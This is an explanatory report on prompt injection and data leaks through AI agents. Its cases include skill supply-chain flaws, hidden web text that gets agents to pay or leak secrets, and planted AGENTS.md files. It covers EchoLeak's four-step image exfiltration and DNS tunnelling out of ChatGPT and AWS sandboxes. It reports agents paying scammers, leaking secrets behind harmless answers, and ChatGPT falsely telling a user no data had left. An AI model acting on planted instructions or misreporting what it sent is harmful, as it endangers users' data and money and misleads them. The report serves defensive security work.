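An agent can pass a stranger's text to other software, which may run it as code. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often this could happen through skills whose authors meant no harm. The researchers examined all 48,682 skills listed on ClawHub in March 2026 and ran a live agent on 200 of them.

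In the same year, people also found instructions to agents on websites, on the computer of a company's customer and in a cloud provider's replies. None of the three reports on these findings shows that an agent working for a real user paid money, ran malware or gave away data as a result.

### How a city name becomes a command

The attacker in the study controls only outside content, such as an email, a document or a web page. The attacker can read a skill's published code but cannot change it or influence the registry, the model or the user's request.

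Li and colleagues explain the danger with a travel skill. Its SKILL.md file gives the agent a command for looking up a trip, with a blank for the city. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to arrange the trip described in an email. The assistant fills the blank with the destination from the email, which becomes an argument, information a program receives when it starts. The assistant then passes the completed command to a shell, the program that runs typed commands.

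Some characters have a special meaning in a shell and can make it treat part of an argument as a separate command. If the sender wrote such a command in the destination field, the shell will run it with Maria's permissions.

This can happen in two places. On the agent-shell path, the agent's own shell runs the planted command before it starts the skill, so it makes no difference how well the skill is written. On the skill-flaw path, the text reaches the skill unchanged and the skill runs it, for example because it builds a shell command from the unchecked city name.

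One real travel skill on ClawHub had this kind of flaw in nine places. It also stored login tokens and passengers' identity numbers on the user's disk. However, the commands in its SKILL.md bypassed the flawed code. When the researchers tested it with a live agent, the agent's shell ran the planted command before any of the skill's code started.

### Known flaws in dependencies, mostly out of reach

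Most skills on ClawHub declare no dependencies. Among those that do, the researchers could determine the exact versions of the dependencies for 3,128 skills. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%) used at least one version with a publicly known security flaw, so a scanner for outdated packages would have produced alarming results.

In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author first published the skill. The share is 57.1% counting only versions the author had pinned. These flaws had been public for a median of 676 days, and a corrected version nearly always existed.

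Among Python skills, pip freeze lists published by five authors account for 1,158 of the 1,350 exact package versions with known flaws. These lists include every package on a machine, whether or not the skill needs it. One author had copied a single list into 40 skills.

Six months later, skill authors had released updates for 55% of the affected skills, but they had upgraded or removed the flawed dependency in only 1.7% of the cases that the researchers could recheck.

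Even so, most of these flaws posed little danger from planted text. Agent input could reach the flawed function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. A skill typically uses a small part of each library, and three-quarters of the recorded flaws were in packages that the skill did not load when it ran. Many of the reachable flaws were also minor. Only 5 skills had a reachable flaw of a type that Li and colleagues considered relevant to agents, such as one that lets an outsider run code. Fifteen others could leak a login, but only if the user stored it in a particular file.

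The researchers also tried to exploit 14 dependency flaws in an isolated sandbox and failed every time. Fourteen flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with their reading of the code. A scanner that flagged all 1,555 skills would produce 33 alerts for every one skill with a reachable flaw.

These results apply only to accidental flaws, not to hijacked releases such as the malicious version of LiteLLM.

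### Flaws in the skills' own code

Mistakes in the skills' own code were rarer but much easier to exploit. The researchers' scanner looked for places where input from the agent could run as a command or program code. It flagged 848 skills, and manual review confirmed 315 of them.

One confirmed skill helps people read e-books. It sends excerpts to a language model, asks for a short program to find the chapters, and runs whatever program comes back. Someone who hides an instruction in the book could get their own code into that program, and it would run with access to the user's login keys. The skill's developer built each step on purpose, so there is no single faulty line for a rule to match.

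The researchers reproduced 22 flaws of this general kind in the sandbox and exploited 21. The remaining skill checked its input and rejected the test text. These tests delivered the harmful input directly to the skill, so they show that the flaws were real but not that an agent would pass such input to the skill. The researchers also chose some of the cases to cover different types of flaw, so 21 out of 22 is not an estimate of the success rate across all skills.

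Li and colleagues also looked for two risks that come from the way agents work. An agent may follow a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md. A skill may also print a password or key in its output. The agent software adds that output to the prompt, where a later planted instruction could exploit the password or key.

| Risk | Skills flagged | Skills confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
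| Agent input reaches a known flaw in a dependency | 1,555 | 47 | 3.0% |
| Agent input reaches a flaw in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 | 37.1% |
| SKILL.md has an instruction to download a script and run it at once, under an installation heading | 202 | 192 | 95.0% |
| SKILL.md has the same instruction anywhere | 727 | 445 | 61.2% |
| The skill prints a password or key | 433 | 22 | 5.1% |

A regular expression did well with the installation instructions because they have a recognisable form. Matches under an installation heading were correct 95% of the time, compared with 48% elsewhere in the file. Other patterns did much worse. One meant to find secrets in a program's settings matched 2,232 skills, mostly because of security warnings and placeholder text.

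After correcting for such errors, the researchers estimated that 910 skills had a risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, but only about 40 had one in a separate installer script. A scanner that checked only installer scripts would miss most of these skills. An instruction in SKILL.md has no effect unless an agent follows it, and the study did not test how often agents would.

The counts of confirmed flaws are probably too low. The code scan covered only Python and JavaScript, and a sample suggested that the scan for printed credentials missed about 125 leaks. The code was also hard to judge. Two researchers independently labelled all 848 flagged skills and reached a kappa of 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They disagreed mainly about whether the agent or the person running the software controlled a certain value.

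In all, 381 skills had at least one confirmed risk, and only 3 of these had more than one type. Six months later, 83% of the 381 were still on ClawHub.

### What a live agent did with 200 skills

To test whether an agent would deliver planted text to these flaws, the researchers randomly picked 200 of the flagged skills that they had not already used in the sandbox. The sample included false alarms, and reviewers had found a genuine flaw in only 70 of the 200.

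The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and sent its commands to a shell. The researchers put a harmless test command into one field of outside content. They tested each skill six times, three with an added instruction telling the agent to pass the field on unchanged and three without it.

The agent executed the planted command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). A follow-up test showed that the command worked through a flaw in the skill itself with only 10 skills (5.0%).

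| Outcome | Skills with a genuine flaw | Skills flagged by mistake | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Command ran, but not through a flaw in the skill | 31 | 56 | 87 |
| Text reached the suspect code, but a missing dependency stopped it | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| A check inside the skill blocked it | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Agent could not reach the suspect code | 13 | 54 | 67 |
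| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

A real flaw in a skill's code made surprisingly little difference to whether the command ran. It ran with 41 of the 70 flawed skills (59%) and 56 of the 130 that had no such flaw (43%). More than half of the successful attacks therefore involved skills that even a scanner that found every flaw in the code without error would have passed.

The 48.5% comes from a sample of the 1.7% of skills that the scanner had flagged, so it does not apply to ClawHub as a whole. More than half of all skills contain no code. But the agent-shell path doesn't require a flaw, so skills that the scanner never flagged could be exposed too, though the study did not test any of those with a live agent.

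### Starting skills without a shell

Li and colleagues then repeated the test on the 97 exploited skills, first with the shell still in place. The attack worked again on 92 of them (94.8%). They then replaced the shell with a tool that starts a program directly and passes it a list of separate arguments. The special characters have no effect in such a list, so the travel skill would receive them as part of the city name. The attack now worked on only 10 of the 97 (10.3%), all of which had a confirmed flaw.

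Removing the agent's shell would have protected more of the 97 exploitable skills than correcting the skills themselves. At least 82 would have remained exploitable even if every author had corrected their skill, because in those cases the attack succeeded only when a shell was present. Without a shell, 10 would have remained exploitable if no author had corrected anything, and those skills do need repairs. Li and colleagues advise authors to check all input at the point where it enters the skill.

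The researchers recommend the shell-free method for the commands that a skill documents. In their test, the replacement tool also refused to start a shell as an ordinary program. But coding agents often need a shell for other work, and a planted instruction might lead an agent to use it. The method also can't stop an agent from misusing a tool that works as intended, such as one that makes payments.

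Limiting a skill's access would reduce the damage from attacks that still succeed. Among 264 skills with confirmed code flaws, 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code, so one planted command could read a password and send it to the attacker.

The model accidentally blocked some attacks. In a pilot study, it rewrote values such as city names in ordinary language, which removed the planted command in all nine trials. It passed other kinds of values on unchanged, and an explicit instruction in the outside content could stop it from rewriting. In the main test, 21 skills were vulnerable only when the researchers added such an instruction. The larger GPT-4o refused values that it recognised as code, but the researchers tested it on only five skills.

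The figure might be much lower than 48.5% with current models, since some resist planted instructions far better than GPT-4o mini. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their exact rates are specific to the test. The difference between using and avoiding a shell is more likely to hold for other models, because a shell interprets a given command the same way whichever model wrote it.

### Web pages that asked agents for money

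An attacker doesn't need to run code on a user's machine if the agent can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a report the security company Zscaler released in the summer of 2026, describes a website that posed as a Python library's documentation. Its makers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with an installation problem would be likely to find it.

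The site's operators claimed, in text hidden from visitors and in metadata meant for search engines, that a developer had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The site also made this offer openly to human visitors. It accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and issued a fake licence key after a cryptocurrency payment. Zscaler traced the operation to ten GitHub repositories that led to sites of this kind.

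Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, and tried it with 26 models. Four of them paid: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two of Meta's Llama models. The test used no real money, and Zscaler set no spending limit so it could measure the worst case.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency investments. Its hidden text instructed models to treat it as the official site and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also showed them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Giving an agent the correct addresses of the services it uses would therefore help against imitations, but it would not have helped with the Python library, which had no genuine version.

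Zscaler says its tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact", but the payments took place only in its sandbox. The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, though SC Media reports that no payment matched the small sum the site requested. Zscaler suggests that the attackers may have used the wallet in earlier scams. An agent could also have paid by card, which would have left no public record.

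OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, lists financial losses among the results of the two campaigns. Zscaler's report documents no losses, and the OECD entry's text is labeled as AI-generated.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. A spending limit would still cap the total loss, but preventing the first payment would probably require the agent to ask its user before paying anyone new.

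### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, another security company, Forever Security, reported planted instructions that an agent had already begun to follow. *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents project instructions, such as how to run tests, and Codex reads them when it starts in a folder. This file looked like ordinary engineering notes but included an instruction to install a known malicious npm package.

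Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran. The company found a real attempt, but it doesn't claim that the attack did any damage.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever Security showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page and received a harmless file. By default, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved it without asking and displayed a notification, while Brave asked for approval. The demonstration does not show that a website delivered the customer's file. Forever Security's summary for managers blurs the difference between the demonstration and the real attack by describing the web route and then saying that the company caught the attack on a real machine.

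The company also tested the attacker's file with Codex on an isolated virtual machine. David reports a success rate above 90%, though most of the trials used a harmless program instead of the malware. The file caused Codex to add a tool server to its settings, which apply to the whole machine, so the server would also have started in later sessions in other folders. As with SANDWORM_MODE, a user could have found the unfamiliar entry by checking the settings.

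For Claude Code, Forever Security wrote its own file, designed to redirect the agent's traffic and capture a login token. This worked in about half of the tests. We can't infer from this result how Claude Code would have responded to the attacker's file, so comparing the two products by these rates would be unfair.

The attack also depends on someone starting an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security, which sells protection against such attacks, says about half of its customers do this. Elsewhere on the same page, it says half of the companies it measured had employees who used coding assistants at all. David could not check the company's figures.

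Signature-based scanners often miss malicious instruction files, according to Google Cloud, just as they miss harmful prose in skills. In this case, a simple list of known threats stopped the attack, but it matched the package the agent tried to install rather than the text that prompted the installation. A new malicious package would not have been on the list.

David advises people never to start an agent in Downloads or any folder they do not control, and to treat instruction files like code. NVIDIA recommends security tools that protect AGENTS.md files and report unexpected changes. To catch this attack, such a tool would also have needed to report new files, since the planted file may not have replaced an existing one.

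Agents at large companies have followed planted guidance in at least one test. *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (Tom's Hardware) reports an experiment with llms.txt, a file website owners use to guide language models.

### Alibaba Cloud's questions to visiting agents

At the start of December 2026, a developer found instructions to his agent in replies from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider whose service he had chosen to use. The agent had spent about an hour looking up servers, databases and bills through the company's official command-line tool. Then, instead of the usual results, some replies contained about 7,000 bytes of English text addressed to the agent.

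According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the information requested in the text included the user's login name and email address, the computer's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and tools. Cornelißen's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that the text contained a threat to reject the agent's requests and an offer to unlock further ones if the agent complied.

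To check whether someone had tampered with the connection, the developer used a separate program, which received the same text over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The text appeared only when a request carried the exact identifier of the official tool. The developer ran these checks on one computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the result.

Alibaba Cloud confirmed on 2 December that it had sent the text. It said that a high rate of requests from an AI agent had triggered a security measure meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from normal use, and that it would have used the information only for security. The company said it would in future take such measures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use, and would no longer deliver them as prompts.

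The Hacker News points out that this explanation is incomplete, because the developer also received the text after a single request. His earlier hour of heavy use might have marked his account or computer. Alibaba Cloud's documentation page *AI Mode* describes an optional setting that labels requests as coming from an agent, to help with troubleshooting and usage statistics. No published evidence connects this setting with the incident.

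There is also no evidence that any agent supplied the data. The developer sent none, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any from other customers. The company's admission does establish that it sent the instructions deliberately, whereas nobody has identified the sender in the case of the Downloads file.

Checking the publisher would not have protected this developer, because he was using the official tool and a genuine connection. A better warning sign was that his queries needed none of the requested information. Agent software could ask the user before an agent reads personal settings that its task doesn't require. A list of approved internet addresses would have helped little because, according to Cornelißen, the agent was supposed to send the data to the same Alibaba domain.

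## EchoLeak: data leaving through links, images and trusted services

A list of approved addresses also failed to prevent attacks using EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. With a single email, an outsider could make Copilot send a company's internal data out through an image in its answer. The data got past the list because one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch other addresses on request.

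### From an email to an image

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching their mailbox, files and chats and adding the relevant material to the model's prompt. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can send its employees email that Copilot may later retrieve. The original disclosure, by the security company Aim Security, is Ravia's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025). It describes an attack in four steps:

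1. The attacker sends an email with planted instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to detect such text, but the researchers phrased theirs as advice to a human reader, and the classifier missed it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The researchers' email covered many office topics, which made retrieval more likely.
3. The model follows the instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
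4. The employee's browser tries to load the image as soon as it displays the answer. The request includes the full address, so whoever runs the server there can read the data.

Microsoft had two safeguards against the last two steps. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but its filter recognised only some of the ways to write them. The browser also applied a content security policy, which let the Copilot page load images only from a list of domains that did not include the attacker's.

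However, the policy did allow a Microsoft Teams domain, and one service there would fetch another address named in a request. The browser sent Teams a request containing the attacker's address and the stolen data, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker. The policy governs only the browser's own requests, so it could not block the one from the Teams server. Aim had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but that route required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker.

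Aim called this a zero-click flaw because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, though the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer contained no hint of where the instructions had come from.

Leaks through images were known before EchoLeak. In the Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger writes that he reported one to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. Ravia claims novelty more narrowly, arguing that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot to a malicious source or severely limited what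 data could leave.

### The fix, and a similar flaw a year later

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). The academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

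Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The entry at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes both scores and an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed no exploitation. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected customers, but did not explain in its statement how it had checked. Aim knew of no victims either. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, which is accurate only in that researchers demonstrated it on a real product.

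Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) disclosed a related flaw in Copilot's enterprise search. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained the instructions, but the data left in almost the same way. Copilot's answer contained an image address at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Copilot neutralised images only after it had finished writing its answer, and by then the browser had already requested this one.

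Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025, so Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak appears to have left at least one similar route open. Varonis advises security teams to check their own lists for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users. Microsoft has fixed SearchLeak too, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Varonis presented a proof of concept rather than an observed attack.

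### Email, public posts and other return channels

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, uses the term "return channel" for the route by which an attack's results reach the attacker. It is one of seven components in a model that McHugh, of the security company Preamble, proposed in August 2026. The model is meant to let analysts compare attacks by what each part does, even when the wording has nothing in common. Its return channels include these:

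| Return channel | How the data reaches the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent or the user's browser requests an address that contains the data | EchoLeak |
| Email | The agent sends the attacker a message | A malicious skill that had the agent send hidden copies of a user's email |
| Public post | The agent publishes the data where the attacker can read it | IdentityMesh, in which an agent posted private email content as a public comment on GitHub |
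| Link for the user | The answer includes a link with the data in its address, and the user clicks it | An attack on Slack's AI assistant |

McHugh also lists name lookups and, when the attacker is the user, the agent's direct answer. Some attacks, such as those that destroy data, need no return channel.

A control on one channel may leave the others open. Blocking images does not stop an agent that can send email from leaking data that way. An agent with the blanket GitHub access that the NSA warned about could pass data to an attacker without the data leaving GitHub.

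PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram load previews of the links in a message, which makes the same kind of request as a click. A link that would otherwise leak data only when the user clicked it therefore leaks the data as soon as the agent posts it. OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when people used it through Telegram.

### Silent Egress: leaks behind a harmless answer

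EchoLeak put the stolen data into Copilot's answer, where a better filter could have found it. An agent that can make its own web requests may leak data in a tool call and then give an ordinary answer. In *Silent Egress*, a February 2026 study from eBay, Lan, Kaul and colleagues measured how often this happened under conditions that favoured the attacker.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and had to summarise a web page. Its software automatically fetched the page and put the text into the prompt, which also held a secret such as an access key. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server.

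The researchers planted the instruction in the page's title, description, body or links. They tried each position with and without redirects, and told the agent to send the secret either whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). It did so in 238 of 240 runs when instructed to send the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when instructed to send it in pieces. Those 185 runs include any contact with the server, so the attacker may not have received every piece in all of them. Redirects made almost no difference. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

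In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless. Checking only that answer would have missed the leak, because the agent had already sent the secret out in a tool call that the answer did not mention.

Attackers split a secret to get past filters that look for a complete password in a single request. In the study, splitting reduced the share of runs with a recognisable leak in the first request from 97% to 26%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports a share of only 16% for the first three requests, which by its own definition can't be lower than the share for the first request alone.

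The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Standing instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction and labels together | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
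| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |

The standing instruction helped, but the agent still leaked data in 20 of the 30 runs. With labels added, it leaked data in 17, a difference too small to show that the labels had any effect.

The two controls on addresses blocked every attempt, largely because of how the researchers set up the test. They chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the approved list, so the list was bound to block it. The rule for suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", which appeared in the paper's own example of an attack address. Neither test included an approved service that would fetch the attacker's address, so the results don't show that such controls would have stopped EchoLeak.

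The results for filters that inspect the data are harder to interpret, because a filter on outgoing requests should not affect what the agent attempts. Yet the agent tried to send data in only 23% of runs with the word filter, and never with a filter that looked for random-looking strings. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings while the filter was active, but they don't explain how information about the filter could have reached the model.

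The 88% leak rate is a poor guide to current agents because it comes from one small model with few instructions and a secret in plain view. Lan and colleagues expect stronger models to be more vulnerable, for the reason Wang and colleagues gave in their study of tool poisoning. The 3% leak rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's newer tests is evidence against this, although their malicious instructions were in tool descriptions, not web pages.

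OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses. The company gives no overall rate, but it describes a 2025 email attack that worked in half of its tests.

### Controls on what an agent may load

Like David C, Microsoft advises developers to assume that some planted instructions will succeed. If one does, a control at the point where data would leave can still prevent the leak.

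The simplest control is not to load images or previews automatically. This would have removed the zero-click part of EchoLeak, although the employee could still have clicked a link that the filter missed. Neowin reports that Copilot Chat now keeps links that appear in its source material and checks a link's reputation when the user clicks it. A link copied unchanged from an email can't contain data that Copilot found in another document. But a reputation check may not flag a server that an attacker has just set up.

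Lists of approved domains have weaknesses even when they include no service like the one at Teams. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that the frequent warnings from strict lists can cause consent fatigue. Redirects are the easier problem, because the agent's own software makes the second request and can check it. In EchoLeak, a Microsoft server made the second request, which the browser could not detect. A safe list would have to exclude services that fetch arbitrary addresses, unless their operators limited what those services fetch.

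OpenAI's solution is to check the whole address instead of the domain. An independent crawler records addresses on the public web without access to anyone's conversations, and ChatGPT may load an address automatically only if the crawler has already recorded it. An address with a newly inserted secret would not be in the crawler's records. For any unrecorded address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. Judging by its design rather than a test, this check would probably have stopped EchoLeak too, because the full Teams address was new even though its domain was trusted.

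Embrace The Red calls the check a significant improvement but says small leaks remain possible. The agent's choice of which public page to open can carry information, so a set of harmless addresses can serve as a covert channel. Rehberger suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address in one session, which would limit how much an attacker could learn. Developers also have to apply the check in every product, and OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps once lacked an earlier version of it.

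Anthropic designed Claude's page-fetching tool to avoid such leaks too. Willison praises the design in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* but notes that researcher Ayush Paul found a hole in it in 2026.

OpenAI also offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, which turns features off instead of judging individual requests. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages and does not retrieve images from the web. Agent mode and Deep Research are unavailable. An attack that relied on loading an outside image, as EchoLeak did, would have no way to send its data.

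OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that planted instructions can still affect an answer and that data can still leak, for instance through connected apps. Administrators of company workspaces choose which apps stay on. If they keep one that can send email or post publicly, an attacker still has a way to get data out. The mode also does not affect Codex's network access, which developers have to restrict separately.

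A company can instead keep outside email away from the assistant. In 2025, Ravia knew of no setting that would have let an administrator prevent EchoLeak. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a policy that now blocks Copilot from using outside email. The policy would have stopped the attack however the attacker worded the email, provided the message came from outside. However, it also prevents Copilot from finding useful messages from customers and suppliers.

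*Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) compares this policy with a Microsoft Defender filter that blocks only suspected injections, before they reach the mailbox. The filter leaves Copilot more useful than the policy does, but it has to detect the attack, which Microsoft's earlier classifier failed to do.

Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against each step of EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments, and their ratings are not always consistent with their text. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their table, they rate using only internal sources by default as failing to prevent the zero-click leak. They also write there that a strict content security policy would have worked. Copilot already had such a policy, so this is true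 only if the policy's list of allowed services excludes ones like the service at Teams.

### Outbound requests as a measure of safety

Lan and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an agent's safety by the requests it makes, not only by its answers. This worked well in their experiment because they controlled the attacker's server and knew that any contact with it was a leak. Their false-alarm rate of zero counted only requests to that server. A company doesn't know an attacker's address in advance, so it would have to pick out one leak among many legitimate requests. If an attacker split the data across several requests, the company would also have to compare requests across a whole session.

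EchoLeak would have been hard to find in a company's own logs, which would have shown an employee's browser contacting Microsoft Teams, as is normal in an office that uses Microsoft's software. The stolen data would have been visible only in a log that recorded full web addresses, and Microsoft's server, rather than the employee's browser, sent the request to the attacker.

The Record reports a similar problem with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The researchers who discovered the attack found that it left no network evidence for the business customer. Companies that use hosted agents therefore depend on the provider to record outbound requests and share those records.

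## Code sandboxes that leaked data through DNS

Agents often write and run short programs, for example to add up the columns of a spreadsheet. Providers usually run this code in a sandbox without web access, so that a malicious program can't send data out. Two sandboxes, one at OpenAI and one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), blocked web traffic but let programs look up domain names. Researchers showed that a program could send data out through these lookups alone.

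### Why a lookup can carry a message

Before a program contacts a website, it needs the site's numerical address. It sends the site's name to a resolver, a server that looks up addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver doesn't already have the address, it queries the domain's name server. Anyone who owns a domain can run its name server and record the names in the queries it receives.

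The name can therefore carry a message. If a program looks up tuesday.example.com, whoever runs the name server for example.com can learn the word "tuesday", even if the program never connects to a website. The answer can carry information back. The program contacts only the sandbox's resolver, which passes the question to the outside server.

Domain names are short, so leaking a large file would take many lookups, but leaking a password or a one-line diagnosis takes only a few. Security researchers call this kind of covert channel DNS tunnelling.

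### ChatGPT's code runtime

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 30 March 2026), a security company's report, describes a leak from the container where ChatGPT runs code and analyses files. OpenAI had said that this environment could not make direct outbound requests. When the researchers tested it, direct connections failed but DNS lookups still worked.

The attack needed a malicious prompt in the conversation. A user might paste one in because a website advertised it as a way to unlock paid features. An attacker could also build the instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that one person sets up and others use.

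The researchers demonstrated the leak with a GPT that posed as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, and the GPT replied with an ordinary medical assessment. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. The DNS queries could carry only a little data, but that was enough because the model had already reduced the document to its most sensitive conclusion.

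ChatGPT normally shows the user the destination and asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but here it gave no warning. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not.

Check Point says the model gave no warning because it treated its environment as closed and so didn't recognise the lookups as a data transfer. This is plausible, but the researchers report no comparison with a model that had been told about the open route. Users couldn't tell from the lack of a warning whether data had left. A limit on the resolver would have worked regardless of how the model treated its environment.

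The channel also let the researchers send commands into the container and receive the results. These exchanges never appeared in the conversation, so they bypassed the checks that ChatGPT applies to its answers.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February, more than five weeks before the report came out. The Hacker News (2026) reported that there was no evidence of malicious use, but did not say who had looked or in which records.

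### The AWS sandbox

AgentCore Code Interpreter is an AWS service that runs code for other companies' agents. Customers choose how much network access the code gets. AWS originally advertised one setting, sandbox mode, as offering "complete isolation with no external access".

Kinnaird McQuade of the security company BeyondTrust (2026) tested that description. A program in the sandbox tried to contact an outside server and reported that it had failed, but the server's records showed that the DNS lookup had arrived. AWS took seven and a half months to close the route permanently.

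| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the leak to AWS |
| 22 October 2025 | AWS reproduces a full demonstration and acknowledges its impact |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS says it has rolled the fix back and is working on a more robust one |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS says it will change the documentation instead of fixing the leak |
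| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the route, according to BeyondTrust |

Unit 42 found the same leak independently and reported it to AWS on 17 November, the day BeyondTrust learned of the rollback.

AWS maintained that the service was working as expected. Sandbox mode gives code access to Amazon S3, the company's storage service, and AWS said it had enabled name resolution so that code could look up S3's address. It advised customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which runs the code in a private network that the customer controls.

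The sandbox had to resolve some names to reach S3, but that doesn't explain why it resolved every name on the internet. Gebala's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* reports a test on 26 April, after the fix, in which code in the sandbox could still connect to S3 but lookups of outside names failed. AWS could therefore restrict lookups without cutting off storage. The restriction may have caused other difficulties in November, since AWS attributed the rollback only to "other factors". AWS described the behaviour as intended, but gave the leak a high severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

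Gebala writes that AWS had already tightened the sandbox when Unit 42 published its research on 7 April. A test on 26 April can't establish what had changed by 7 April, and BeyondTrust's date is eight days after Unit 42's publication. BeyondTrust's page still has older advice and answers that describe the leak as open, so a reader who skips the update at the top could think it still is.

After the researchers' reports, AWS's developer guide stated that sandboxed code could reach S3 and perform DNS resolution. A later version, AWS's *Resource management*, describes "limited external network access to AWS services" and mentions S3 but not DNS. AWS also offers an automated compliance check, AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which tests whether a customer-configured interpreter uses a private network. It marks both sandbox mode and the mode that allows full internet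 access as non-compliant.

### What the code could reach

In the ChatGPT demonstration, the attacker obtained what the user had typed or uploaded. The AWS sandbox could expose much more, because customers can attach a role to it, which is a set of permissions that lets a program use other AWS services, such as storage and databases.

BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read all the S3 storage in a customer's account and had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and the service that stores its passwords and keys. Other published examples of AgentCore interpreters used the same role. The role is this broad partly because several parts of AgentCore can share it, including a component that connects an agent to other services and may need stored passwords. An interpreter doesn't need those passwords for a task like adding up a spreadsheet.

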